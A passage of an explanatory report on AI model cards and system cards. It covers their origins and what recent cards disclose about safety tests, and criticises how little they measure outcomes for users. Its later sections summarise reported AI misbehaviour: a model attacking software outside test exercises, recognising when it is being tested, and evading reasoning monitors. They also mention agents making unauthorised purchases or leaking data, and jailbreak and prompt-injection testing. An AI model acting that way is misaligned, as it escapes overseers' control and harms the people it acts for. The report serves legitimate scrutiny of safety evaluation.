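# Model cards and system cards: what AI developers report about safety and what they leave out about users

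## What model cards and system cards are

A model card is a document that an AI developer publishes with a trained model. It states the model's intended uses, test results and limits. A system card is a longer document about the model as customers get it, including the filters, instructions and usage rules the company has added. It reports safety tests and gives the company's reasons for releasing the product. Large AI companies now publish one or the other with most of their major models, and outsiders rely on these cards for much of what they know about pre-release testing.

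Researchers invented both documents before chatbots were widely used, for products such as face detectors, comment filters and Instagram's ranking of posts. By late 2026, the leading cards include tests of how a model treats a user in distress. These tests don't measure what happens to such users afterward. The cards' origins are relevant to whether anyone measures and publishes those outcomes, because researchers first designed the cards to expose a different kind of harm.

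### The model card

In the 2010s, people compared models mainly by their average scores on a whole test set, according to *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (Bhat, Coursey and colleagues, 2023). Such an average can hide much higher error rates for some groups. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) cites an audit of three commercial programs that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. The programs were nearly perfect on lighter-skinned men but wrong on up to 33% of darker-skinned women.

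Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, took such cases as their starting point. The team, most of them at Google, observed that errors like these had come to light only after companies put the models into use and the people on the receiving end complained. Other industries had learned the same lesson late. Car makers brought in crash-test dummies with typically female proportions only after researchers found that women were likelier than men to suffer serious head injuries in side impacts. The remedy Mitchell and colleagues proposed was a record of one or two pages, in nine sections:

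1. Model details: who built the model, when, which version it is, what type of model, under what licence, and where to send questions.
2. Intended use: the uses and users the developer had in mind, and the uses that are out of scope.
3. Factors: the groups of people, the equipment (a type of camera, say) and the surroundings (poor light) across which performance may vary.
4. Metrics: the measures of performance, the reasons for choosing them, and any cut-off score that turns the model's output into a yes or a no.
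5. Evaluation data: the test set and why the developer picked it.
6. Training data: the same information if possible, or at least how the groups are distributed in data that the company keeps private.
7. Quantitative analyses: the results, broken down by each factor and by combinations of factors.
8. Ethical considerations: sensitive data, possible harms, who might suffer them, and what the developer did about them.
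9. Caveats and recommendations: whatever remains, such as groups missing from the test set.

Most of the proposal's force is in the seventh section. Suppose that a program for detecting smiles gets 943 of 1,000 test photographs right. Its accuracy is 94.3%, which sounds good. Sorted by age and gender, the same (invented) results might look like this:

| Group | Photographs | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
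| Younger women | 450 | 436 | 96.9% |
| Younger men | 450 | 437 | 97.1% |
| Older women | 50 | 45 | 90.0% |
| Older men | 50 | 25 | 50.0% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 943 | 94.3% |

The program fails on half of the older men, but there are so few of them that this barely changes the average. Splitting the results by gender alone would not expose the problem either, because men come out at 92.4% and women at 96.2%, a gap that a buyer might ignore. Mitchell and colleagues therefore ask for results on combinations of groups. They call this intersectional analysis, after the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw. Crenshaw's example was a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. The judges saw that the company hired women and hired Black people, but missed that the women were white secretaries and the Black employees were men in the factory.

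Accuracy also combines errors that matter to different people. The operators of a surveillance system may care most about the faces it misses, while people under surveillance care more about false matches. Mitchell and colleagues therefore wanted developers to report the error rates separately and explain which they had prioritized.

One of the two sample cards in "Model Cards for Model Reporting" is for a smile detector tested on a public collection of celebrity photographs. The detector's intended uses are adding cartoon smiles to pictures, finding cheerful photographs in an album, and describing images to blind people. Detecting emotion is out of scope because the people who labelled the photographs judged only how faces looked. The results are split by age and gender. When the detector classified a face as smiling, it was wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. The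 card's caveats include the lack of labels for race and skin type in the test data, although earlier research had found large errors related to both.

Mitchell and colleagues named seven kinds of reader for model cards: AI practitioners, model developers, software developers, policymakers, organisations deciding whether to adopt a model, technically informed individuals who want to adapt one, and people affected by a model, who might use the card "to pursue remedies". The card offered affected people evidence about the model's errors. Someone whom a face detector kept missing, for example, could point to the error rate for people like her. But none of the card's nine sections asks the developer to find out later how affected people fared. The eighth comes closest, because it asks for the likely victims, probability and size of any harm, but even there a developer may record that these "remain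 unknown".

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" concedes that a card's usefulness and accuracy depend on the integrity of whoever writes it. It considers it unlikely that the format could soon be standardised enough to prevent misleading results, deliberate or not, and recommends outside audits alongside the cards. Bhat and colleagues later found a wide gap between the nine proposed sections and what developers filled in.

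### Documents for data and for services

Two related proposals appeared in the same year. Gebru and colleagues wanted every dataset to carry a datasheet, like the sheet of operating characteristics and test results that comes with an electronic component. Their datasheet has seven groups of questions that follow a dataset's life: motivation, composition, collection, cleaning and labelling, uses, distribution, and maintenance. Some of the questions concern the people the data describes, such as whether they consented to its collection and could later withdraw.

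*FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018), a paper from IBM, modeled AI documentation on the declaration in which a manufacturer vouches that a product meets a standard. A FactSheet describes the purpose, performance, safety and security of a whole AI service, and how the supplier built and trained it. One service may chain together several models, and Arnold and colleagues pointed out that safe components can add up to an unsafe system. They also thought that suppliers should not choose their own metrics and test conditions, since a supplier may pick the ones that make the service look good.

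### The system card

The same concern with the whole system led to the system card. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) introduced a prototype that covered how Instagram ranks posts in its feed. Meta argued that model cards left out too much. A model that recognises what is in a picture may help remove harmful posts in one product and recommend posts in another, but its model card would be the same for both. *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning*, by Procope, Cheema and colleagues, describes the design. A reader would open a page with a diagram of the system's parts, click through to the model card for each, and follow an example input through the system, changing it to see how the output changed.

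This document was meant to explain a product to ordinary users, among others. Procope and colleagues expected that end users might want to know which of their information a system used, for what purpose, and how to opt out. Meta (2023) kept to that purpose in publishing 22 system cards on how AI selects what people see on Facebook and Instagram.

OpenAI used the name for a different kind of document. It wrote a system card for its image generator DALL·E 2 and then, in March 2023, one for the language model GPT-4. In a footnote, the *GPT-4 System Card* cites both model cards and system cards as inspiration, and counts use policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse as parts of the system. The document starts with a list of dangers, from false statements to help with weapons, which OpenAI had explored with more than 50 outside experts. It has no diagram for curious users. Throughout,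 it compares an early version of GPT-4, with few safeguards, to the version that went on sale. It then describes the measures that account for the difference and gives some figures for their success. For instance, GPT-4 complied with requests for forbidden content 82% less often than GPT-3.5. A chapter called "Deployment Preparation" presents the launch as a balance between reducing risk, allowing good uses and learning from experience.

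That order makes the card an argument that OpenAI was justified in releasing the product. Mitchell and colleagues had expected developers to publish a card after a "careful review" found that the model's benefits outweighed its risks. The card would then help other people decide whether the model suited them. The GPT-4 card describes the review itself, and its important readers include critics and governments as well as customers. Outsiders learn far more from this than from two pages of error rates, but they learn it from a company with an interest in the outcome. Arnold and colleagues had raised the same problem about suppliers and their metrics. OpenAI did publish harmful answers from the early version, and it called its own safeguards limited and, in some cases, brittle.

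The GPT-4 card even has a section, "Overreliance", on how the model might affect its users. In it, OpenAI warned that people who grow comfortable with the system may stop checking its output, fail to develop new skills or lose ones they have. The section mentions "early studies" but contains no figures, and much of the remedy is advice to the companies that build on GPT-4.

Later cards kept the form. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* lists ChatGPT's refusals and a filter on users' requests among the safeguards. OpenAI's card for the video generator Sora 2 lists invitation-only access, limits on uploads and stricter moderation of content involving minors among the measures for a safe launch. When OpenAI added image generation to GPT-4o, it wrote an addendum to the model's existing card that covered only the added risks.

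A model can have a card while the product built on it has none. *AI System Disclosures* (2024), part of a report on AI accountability by the US government agency NTIA, gives the example of Google, which had published a model card for its PaLM 2 model but nothing comparable for Bard, the chatbot that ran on it. In a comment to the same agency, OpenAI argued that in most cases these documents should "analyze and describe the impacts of a system", because impacts depend on context and real-world interactions as well as on the model. That is a higher standard than reporting how a model behaves in tests.

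Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing* that companies use both labels for much the same reports, and that model cards often discuss the system while system cards often discuss the model. In this report, *model card* means a document about the trained model and *system card* means one about the product, regardless of the document's title.

### Related documents

Readers easily confuse the cards with three other kinds of document, to which the cards often refer.

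| Document | Subject | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | A trained model | Intended use, test results, limits |
| System card | A model as deployed, with its safeguards | Safety tests and the reasons for release |
| Evaluation report | One test or set of tests | Method and results, from the developer or an outside body |
| Safety framework | A company's conduct | Which dangerous capabilities it tests for, and what it does when a model reaches a threshold |
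| Behaviour specification | A model's intended conduct | How the model should act, as in OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution for Claude |

Suppose a chatbot is expected to direct a suicidal user to a crisis line. A behaviour specification would state this rule, and an evaluation report would give the share of test conversations in which the model followed it. The system card might repeat that share, describe any extra safeguard in the app and explain why the company considered the result good enough. If the company's safety framework covered the subject, it could set in advance the minimum share required for release. A company could publish all four documents and still not know whether users who saw the crisis line's number called it.

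### One model, two ways in

A model and a system are hardest to tell apart when a company sells one model in two forms. Programmers use an API, which lets their own software send text to the model and receive its answers. Everyone else uses the company's chat app, which may add hidden instructions, filters and a memory of earlier chats, and may send some messages to a different model. Researchers mostly test through the API because it is cheaper and easier to automate.

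Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, tested whether models score differently through the API than in the chatbot app. Between March and May 2026, they sent identical questions from nine benchmarks (standard test sets) to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, through the API and the app within seconds of each other. They switched off memory and personalisation and opened a new chat for every question. Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher on average through the API, and all seven versions scored higher there. Some rankings also reversed. On a test of social bias, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT-5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% to 91.5%) but lower in the app (90.8% to 93.9%).

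The gap averaged three points but was widest on a test of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter a user against the facts or the user's interests. The researchers gave each model accounts of personal disputes, along with versions rewritten to swap who was right and who was wrong, and counted how often it sided with the writer in both versions. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points better through the API than in the app. A card that reported only the API score would have made the model seem much less sycophantic than it was in the app.

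Wang and colleagues tried to close the accuracy gap by adding the app's hidden instructions to the API request, using versions that had circulated publicly. The typical gap shrank only from 6.5 points to 6.4, though the copies may have been incomplete or out of date. These figures count gaps in either direction, which is why they exceed the average of 3.4.

The differences can be even larger with vulnerable users, and their direction can vary. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to play a user who was sliding into conspiracy theories, mania or grand pseudo-scientific ideas. Each of 14 scenarios was run for 20 turns with GPT-4o and GPT-5, both through the API and in the ChatGPT app, for a total of 56 conversations. Two research assistants graded every reply. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery or treating a delusion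 as true, through the API as in the app. The app version also referred the simulated user to outside help 40 times as often. With GPT-5 the gap was smaller, and the app did somewhat worse than the API.

The study is small, its two graders agreed only moderately, and OpenAI has since replaced the models it tested. Still, OpenAI's documentation had presented these API versions as the way to evaluate what ChatGPT's users get. A reader who relied on those versions would have judged one app too harshly and the other too kindly, without being able to tell which was which.

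Neither team could confirm that the API and the app ran the same model. If a company serves different variants without saying so, part of the gap comes from the models rather than the layers around them. This uncertainty matters less to someone reading a card than to an engineer looking for the cause, because the API results do not describe the app under either explanation. Wang and colleagues ask that anyone who reports a benchmark score also state how they accessed the model.

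Even a careful card for the company's own app would leave out the products that other firms build through the API, each with its own instructions and users. OpenAI acknowledged in the GPT-4 card that safety depends on the setting, since a threat to kill is unacceptable from a chatbot for children but may be fine in a story. It recommended that firms building such products explain the system's abilities and limits to their users.

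Products also change after the card is published. Meta foresaw this in 2022 and considered date-stamping each card. Kirgis and colleagues compared their API results for GPT-5, from early October 2025, with those of an earlier project that had run the same scenarios in mid-August. The model name was the same, but harmful behaviour outweighed helpful behaviour by about ten to one in August, and the proportions had roughly reversed by October.

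## What current system cards report about safety

OpenAI and Anthropic published several major system cards in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 appeared on 1 September, followed by OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. Anthropic released a single card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on 17 November.

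System cards cover one danger at a time. In a typical chapter, developers use test results to answer a question about the model, then draw a conclusion about release or safeguards. Some chapters clearly show how the results led to the decision, but in others it is hard to find any decision that depended on them.

Anthropic and OpenAI order their material differently. Anthropic begins with the tests required by its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's review of an Anthropic card, follows the card's order: weapons and AI research first, then hacking, harmful requests, agents and alignment. OpenAI's Astra card starts with harmful requests on page 7 and doesn't reach the tests under its Preparedness Framework until page 71. OpenAI moved those tests close to the front in the GPT-6.2 card.

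### Weapons, hacking and AI research

Companies cannot directly test whether a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, so they test related skills. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic gave participants, including teams of specialists, hard scientific tasks to do with the model's help. One scenario concerned bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and another rare earths. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes from the card, graders estimated that the same work would have taken 15 working days without the model, compared with an estimate of 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model often misjudged which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

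Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 could not give serious help with novel weapons. It had reached the same conclusion about Opus 5.5, which it treats as able to help with known weapons, and released that model with the biological safeguards already used for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Mowshowitz agreed with the decision on Mythos 5.2 but wanted to know what higher number would have changed it, and called such assessments "a function of vibes". The objection is fair, because the estimate of time saved nearly doubled from one model to the next while estimated feasibility stayed low, and without a stated cut-off a reader can't tell how much either figure affected the decision.

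OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra is its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI still released it, with stronger protections against misuse. Internally, the company also encrypted saved copies of the model, required alignment tests before staff could use it widely, and set up monitoring that alerts people who can stop a task. Some of these controls followed what OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident, in which earlier models misbehaved during difficult hacking exercises.

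Opus 5.5 equalled or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in its card, though Anthropic saw no sign that it could develop new kinds of attack. Anthropic temporarily made its filters stricter than usual, even though they were already blocking some harmless requests. Fable and Mythos differ only in their safeguards. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that both are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations working in those fields can apply for Mythos.

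Both companies also test whether a model can speed up AI research. Anthropic judged that Opus 5.5 was far from replacing its researchers, and that its internal measures did not show AI doubling the pace of development over a sustained period. It said outside testing was consistent with this view. One of the testers was METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR worked unpaid and had ten business days of API access. It used five tasks, including a constrained version of a public contest to train a small language model quickly. METR drafted the summary in the card, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. The work was not meant to verify whether Anthropic had kept to any particular threshold, so it gives some support to the company's conclusion but does not confirm it.

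Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5.2 had also not crossed the relevant threshold was more controversial. Mowshowitz rejected it because METR had estimated, days before the release, that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. On 10 November, one day after the release, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed in current ones.

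### Harmful requests, jailbreaks and agents

The chapters on harmful requests cover more ordinary misuse. Developers test whether the model declines to help with a fraud or a violent plan, and whether it still answers harmless questions that merely sound alarming. They send it requests of both kinds and count the acceptable replies. Tests of how a model treats distressed users and users under 18 are similar.

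OpenAI found that Astra improved on its predecessors with both kinds of request. Anthropic's results for Opus 5.5 were mixed. In longer conversations, the model did better than Opus 5 on biological weapons but worse on surveillance and influence operations. It also gave slightly more harmful answers to single requests, mainly about illegal drugs. Anthropic described the overall performance as "broadly comparable" and released the model despite the declines in some categories.

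A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's refusals. OpenAI tested Astra with a fixed set of jailbreaks, then with automated attackers that read each answer and adjusted their approach. The model passes the second test only if it resists every attempt, so the test gets harder as attackers get more attempts. OpenAI ran both tests without the filters that protect the live product. The scores therefore measure one layer of defence, and the company can use them to judge how much the other layers need to block.

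Agents raise a further problem because they can also take actions, such as browsing the web, running code, sending email or spending money. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or document for the agent to obey. On OpenAI's internal tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of such attacks, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The security company Gray Swan, using its own collection of 1,810 attacks, estimated that attackers would succeed against Astra 8.5% of the time and against GPT-5.6 Sol 27.0% of the time. These figures are compatible with OpenAI's because OpenAI averaged over single queries, whereas Gray Swan gave the attacker 15 tries at each scenario and counted one success as enough.

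The choice of set-up matters just as much in OpenAI's simulated workplaces, where agents handled email, sales and project management. Customers' agents come with written instructions on when to stop and ask for approval, and OpenAI reported results with and without them. Without the instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase or a data leak, in 18.8% of cases, and Astra did so in 3.4%. With them, the rates were 8.0% and 3.0%. The improvement from Sol to Astra was therefore about 15 percentage points without the instructions and 5 points with them.

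In Anthropic's agent tests, Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate security work more often than any other model in the comparison, but it also refused malicious requests least often. Anthropic ran these tests without the additional safeguards of its live products, so the company's case for release depends on safeguards that the scores don't reflect.

### Alignment and oversight

Alignment chapters cover whether a model stays within the limits that its developer and users intend, even when breaking them would help it finish a task. The headline results were good. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from inside OpenAI, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model had the best scores so far on the company's automated behavioural audit. The audit covers roughly 2,000 scenarios, according to Franzen's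 *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (2026).

The outside evaluations in the Astra card were less reassuring. The UK's AI Security Institute put the model through simulated hacking exercises and found that it sometimes attacked software projects outside the exercise. This happened in 60 of 499 runs when the rules didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more clearly. Apollo Research, which had three days for its tests, found little deception. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at one setting and in about half at the highest setting. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

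The Astra card covers oversight in a separate chapter on "monitorability", meaning whether monitors that read the model's reasoning would catch it misbehaving. Astra did worse on this than earlier models, and could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when told to try. OpenAI warned that if the decline continued, it would soon be much less confident that it could detect many kinds of misbehaviour. It released the model because it regards alignment as the main protection and monitoring as an extra one, and because the alignment results had improved. It also extended its monitoring to all outside use in which Astra operates tools.

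The Opus 5.5 card rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" and refers to Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) for the reasoning. The report bases its argument on eight numbered claims, several of them judgements of likelihood, such as that severe hidden misalignment is "very unlikely". A month earlier, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 had called the risk from the company's Fable 5 model "very low". The Opus 5.5 card includes neither that earlier rating nor the argument for the new one.

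### Factual errors, health and model welfare

Hallucinations are false statements that a model presents as fact. To measure them, OpenAI takes ChatGPT conversations in which users reported a factual error, removes identifying details and gives the conversations to the new model. It then counts how often the model makes any error and how often it repeats the one the user reported. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures. These tests start from real users' complaints, which is unusual in the cards, but the scores cover only the model's reply, not whether the original user acted on the false statement. The chapter also gives no error rate that would have delayed the release.

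The health chapter has two parts. One uses HealthBench, a public set of tests for medical answers that has a separate version for clinicians. The other covers conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm.

Anthropic's cards also assess model welfare, meaning whether the model might have states or interests that deserve concern. The evidence on Mythos 5.2 includes automated interviews with the model and findings on how it responds to failing at a task. Mowshowitz found few surprises in these findings, which concern any obligations Anthropic may have to the model more than public safety.

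### From a prompt to a published score

The percentages in these chapters depend on many choices, most of which are visible in OpenAI's "Production Benchmarks", its main test of how models handle harmful requests.

OpenAI tests each new model on conversations that resemble difficult ones from real use of its products. It looks for cases that its existing models handled poorly, because models had come close to perfect scores on an older, easier set. It switches off the product's other safeguards for the test, and a grader checks each of the model's replies and actions against OpenAI's content policies. OpenAI reports the share that passes, called the "safe completion rate", in a table beside the rates of earlier models.

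Suppose a model passes 94% of such a test (an invented figure). As OpenAI warns, the 6% it fails is not the share of ordinary chats that go wrong. Estimating that share requires knowing how common such difficult conversations are. The model would fail in 60 chats per million if they make up one chat in a thousand, but in fewer than one per million if they make up one in a hundred thousand. OpenAI has the traffic data to work this out, but the card doesn't report how common these conversations are. The live product's safeguards would also catch some of the failures, and the score doesn't measure how many.

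OpenAI also does not give the number of conversations in the benchmark, say whether the graders are people or AI models, or report how often a second grader would agree. A slightly careless answer and a dangerous one both count as failures. OpenAI runs the test to check that the model "meets our safety bar", but it does not say what that bar is.

The way OpenAI picks the conversations can also make a new model look safer than it is by comparison with older ones. If a test is built from an older model's failures, a new model that is equally safe will score higher, because the two don't fail on all the same conversations. OpenAI makes a similar point about its fixed jailbreak test, where it expected older models to score lower because the attackers had written the prompts to defeat them. It does not identify which models' failures it used for the Production Benchmarks, so the size of the bias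 is unknown.

Comparing the score with last year's is even harder. OpenAI cautions that policies, graders and test sets change over time, so scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with new ones. Even the figures for older models in the same table may come from later versions of those models. A reader can learn that Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol on this test in September 2026, but can't tell from several years of cards whether the products became safer.

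OpenAI adjusts HealthBench scores for length before publishing them, because longer answers tend to score higher by having more chances to include something the grader rewards. On the main version of the test, it subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adds points at the same rate for shorter answers. Astra's answers averaged 1,760 characters, so its score rose by about 1.4 points, from 56.9 to 58.3.

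| Model | Raw score | Average length (characters) | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 58.4 | 2,313 | 56.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 58.7 | 2,285 | 57.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.6 | 1,764 | 57.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 56.9 | 1,760 | 58.3 |

Astra ranks behind two older models before the adjustment and first after it. The adjustment is reasonable, since padding an answer does not make it safer, and OpenAI publishes the formula and both sets of scores. Few of the other scores in the card include enough detail for a reader to recalculate them.

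Published figures can also be wrong. On 22 September, 19 days after the release, OpenAI replaced Astra's HealthBench scores because it had run the test with the wrong settings. The card's change log records the correction but not the old figures.

### How much space each subject gets

The contents pages of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) allow a simple comparison of how much room each subject received.

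| Chapter | First page | Approximate length in pages |
|---|---|---|
| Model safety (harmful requests, users under 18, images) | 7 | 6 |
| Robustness (jailbreaks, prompt injection) | 13 | 4 |
| Health | 17 | 2 |
| Hallucinations | 19 | 1 |
| Alignment | 20 | 23 |
| Monitorability | 43 | 28 |

Alignment and monitorability together take up about 51 pages, while health takes up about two. The part on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm fills at most one page, since both it and the next chapter begin on page 19.

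Page counts don't measure staff, money or the number of conversations tested, and they don't show that OpenAI cares 25 times as much about one subject as the other. Material about users is scattered through the card. The tests for users under 18 are on pages 10 to 12, and the tests of whether the model deceives its users are in the alignment chapter. That chapter is longer partly because it has a chart for almost every test and describes individual episodes of misbehaviour, while the health chapter fits five models and four tests into one table. Monitorability also involved new methods and bad news, which both need more explanation than an established test does.

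Page counts are better evidence of how much an outsider can check. The reader gets sample cases, a discussion of what the tests might miss, and findings from two outside bodies on alignment, but four short paragraphs and a table on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. OpenAI has since reported on a further mental health test, MentalHealthBench, which has a section in both *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), from 7 October, and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from 26 October.

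### How developers differ

Anthropic's cards are longer than OpenAI's. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, reports that the model's card is 244 pages long, and in *GPT 5.5* calls OpenAI's April 2026 card for GPT-5.5 "stingy". A card can be shorter partly because the same tests can cover several products. OpenAI treated most of GPT-5.5's safety results as good evidence about GPT-5.5 Pro, the same model with more computing power for each answer, and tested Pro separately only where it thought the difference might matter. OpenAI also covers many smaller models in updates and addenda like the two from October, so a customer may have to read two or three documents to learn about one product.

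Google's documents have been much thinner. When Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 came out in late 2025, Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.5* contrasted Google's brief overview with Anthropic's 150 pages. Google described some tests without giving their results, and Anthropic did the same in several places despite its card's length. Google and Meta have both continued to publish cards. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that turns the documents into trading cards so people can compare them and spot what is missing, includes Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3.

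OpenAI and Anthropic published the Astra and Opus 5.5 cards on the day they released the models, so critics could examine each company's case immediately. Critics have to read quickly, though, because new models come out so often. Opus 4.8 came out six weeks after Opus 4.7, and Mowshowitz, who reviews these cards regularly, now concentrates on what has changed since the last one.

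## How the cards test a model's treatment of users

Until October 2025, OpenAI's routine pre-release tests covered suicide and self-harm but not other mental health emergencies or emotional reliance (attachment to or dependence on a chatbot that interferes with a person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations). When OpenAI launched GPT-5 that August, it acknowledged it was still working on better benchmarks for distress. It published the first scores on 27 October in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

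The addendum compares two versions of ChatGPT's default model, from 15 August and 3 October. OpenAI gave both the same kinds of difficult conversation, and an AI model checked whether their replies broke the company's content policies. The share of acceptable replies rose from 50.7% to 97.6% on emotional reliance, and from 27.3% to 92.6% on conversations with signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. These tests did not exist when OpenAI launched GPT-5, so it calculated the August scores later and could not have known them when it decided to launch.

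A companion post, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), reports that more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners helped with the work. It also gives OpenAI's headline figure, an estimate from live ChatGPT conversations that the update led to 65 to 80% fewer replies that fell short of the company's standards. OpenAI measured the improvement in two other ways and got different results.

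| Subject | August model passed | October model passed | Fall in failures on the test | Fall in live conversations | Fall according to clinicians, from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania, delusions | 27% | 92% | 89% | 65% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 61% | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 94% | about 80% | 42% |

The automated test shows the largest improvement on two of the three subjects, and the clinicians' ratings show the smallest on all three. The choice of cases explains some of this, since the new tests, like OpenAI's other Production Benchmarks, draw on its models' past failures. The clinicians also used a different baseline, the older GPT-4o, but that should have made their figure larger. OpenAI had reported after GPT-5's launch that GPT-5 already gave over 25% fewer poor replies than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. A further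 65% cut would bring the total reduction to about 74%, but the clinicians found a reduction of 39%. They may have reviewed harder conversations or applied a stricter standard than the automated judge.

Figures from live use are also less reliable when the problem is rare. OpenAI estimated that only 0.01% of messages, or one in 10,000, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a detector that wrongly flagged just 0.1% of ordinary messages would raise ten false alarms for every real case. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a rare disease and warns that small changes in method can change the results a lot. It therefore also runs separate tests on hard cases before release.

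### From a scenario to a score

Developers build these tests in broadly similar ways. In a hypothetical case, a man has stopped seeing his friends and tells a chatbot every night that nobody else understands him.

1. The developer decides what a good reply looks like. OpenAI writes detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, to the warning signs in a conversation and the behaviour it wants. With this man, the model should be friendly and steer him toward other people.
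2. Staff write or choose a scenario. At Anthropic, policy experts specify the person's character, aims and tactics. OpenAI draws on difficult conversations from real use of its products.
3. In many tests, an AI model plays the man. Such a model is a simulated user.
4. The model under test replies, once or many times.
5. An automated judge, usually another AI model, compares the replies with written criteria. For instance, did the model present itself as a replacement for his friends?
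6. Clinicians grade some replies too, which allows a comparison with the automated grades.

The fourth step varies most. In the simplest version, the model receives one message with no earlier conversation. Anthropic's single-message tests on suicide and self-harm, which it described in December 2025, contain clearly dangerous requests, harmless ones such as questions about prevention research, and ambiguous ones such as requests for fiction. The tests include harmless requests because a model that refused to discuss suicide at all would score perfectly on the dangerous ones.

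Single-message tests miss problems that arise in long conversations, which OpenAI listed in 2025 among the situations where its safeguards needed strengthening. OpenAI's test conversations are often very long, and the company explained in the GPT-5.1 card that it fills the earlier turns with bad replies from past models. In the invented case, the new model would receive a transcript in which "it" had already agreed with the man that his friends were not worth the trouble, and it would then have to change course.

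Giving every model the same transcript makes comparisons fair, but the score reflects how well a model recovers from mistakes already in the transcript, which a better model might never have made. A live simulation, in which the simulated user reacts to each reply, tests whether the model goes wrong by itself. However, no two models have the same conversation, so some of the difference between their scores comes from the simulated user.

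### MentalHealthBench and adversarial simulations

Most conversations about mental health involve problems such as a difficult relationship, everyday stress or worry about a relative, rather than emergencies. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (23 September 2026) argues that existing tests had concentrated on emergencies and graded replies by broad, predefined criteria, which left a gap in what was known about other conversations. More than 80 licensed mental health experts helped develop the new benchmark, which OpenAI made open to other researchers.

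*OpenAI发布心理健康对话基准MentalHealthBench* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site DoNews, reports that the benchmark has 1,215 synthetic conversations in 19 languages, divided among non-urgent, high-risk and emergency situations. The people in them include teenagers, adults and carers. Experts from 22 countries contributed to 5,262 weighted criteria, or a little over four per conversation.

Weighted criteria allow a finer grade than a check for forbidden content. Suppose a woman asks how to help a brother who no longer leaves his room. Experts might give 5 points for asking whether he is in danger, 3 for suggesting a way to start the conversation, 2 for not diagnosing him and 2 for asking how she is coping. A kind, practical reply that does all of this except ask about danger would earn 7 of 12 points, or 58%. It would probably pass a test like those in the October 2025 addendum, because it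 breaks no policy. But if such scores are averaged, a model can make up for missing a danger in one conversation by being thoughtful in several others.

OpenAI's other recent test is called "Dynamic Mental Health Benchmarks with Adversarial User Simulations". It is dynamic because the simulated user's next message depends on the model's last one, and adversarial because the simulated user makes good behaviour difficult. If the model told the lonely man to ring a friend, he might answer that he has none left and that the chatbot is now trying to get rid of him too. OpenAI used these simulations for GPT-6 Astra in September, and for GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra in October.

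OpenAI also tests models on conversations about self-harm in which the danger becomes clear only from several messages taken together. It ran these tests on Astra alone and then with a safeguard called "safety context", which collects warning signs from a user's separate conversations. Astra improved on earlier models in all the test sets.

### Users under 18

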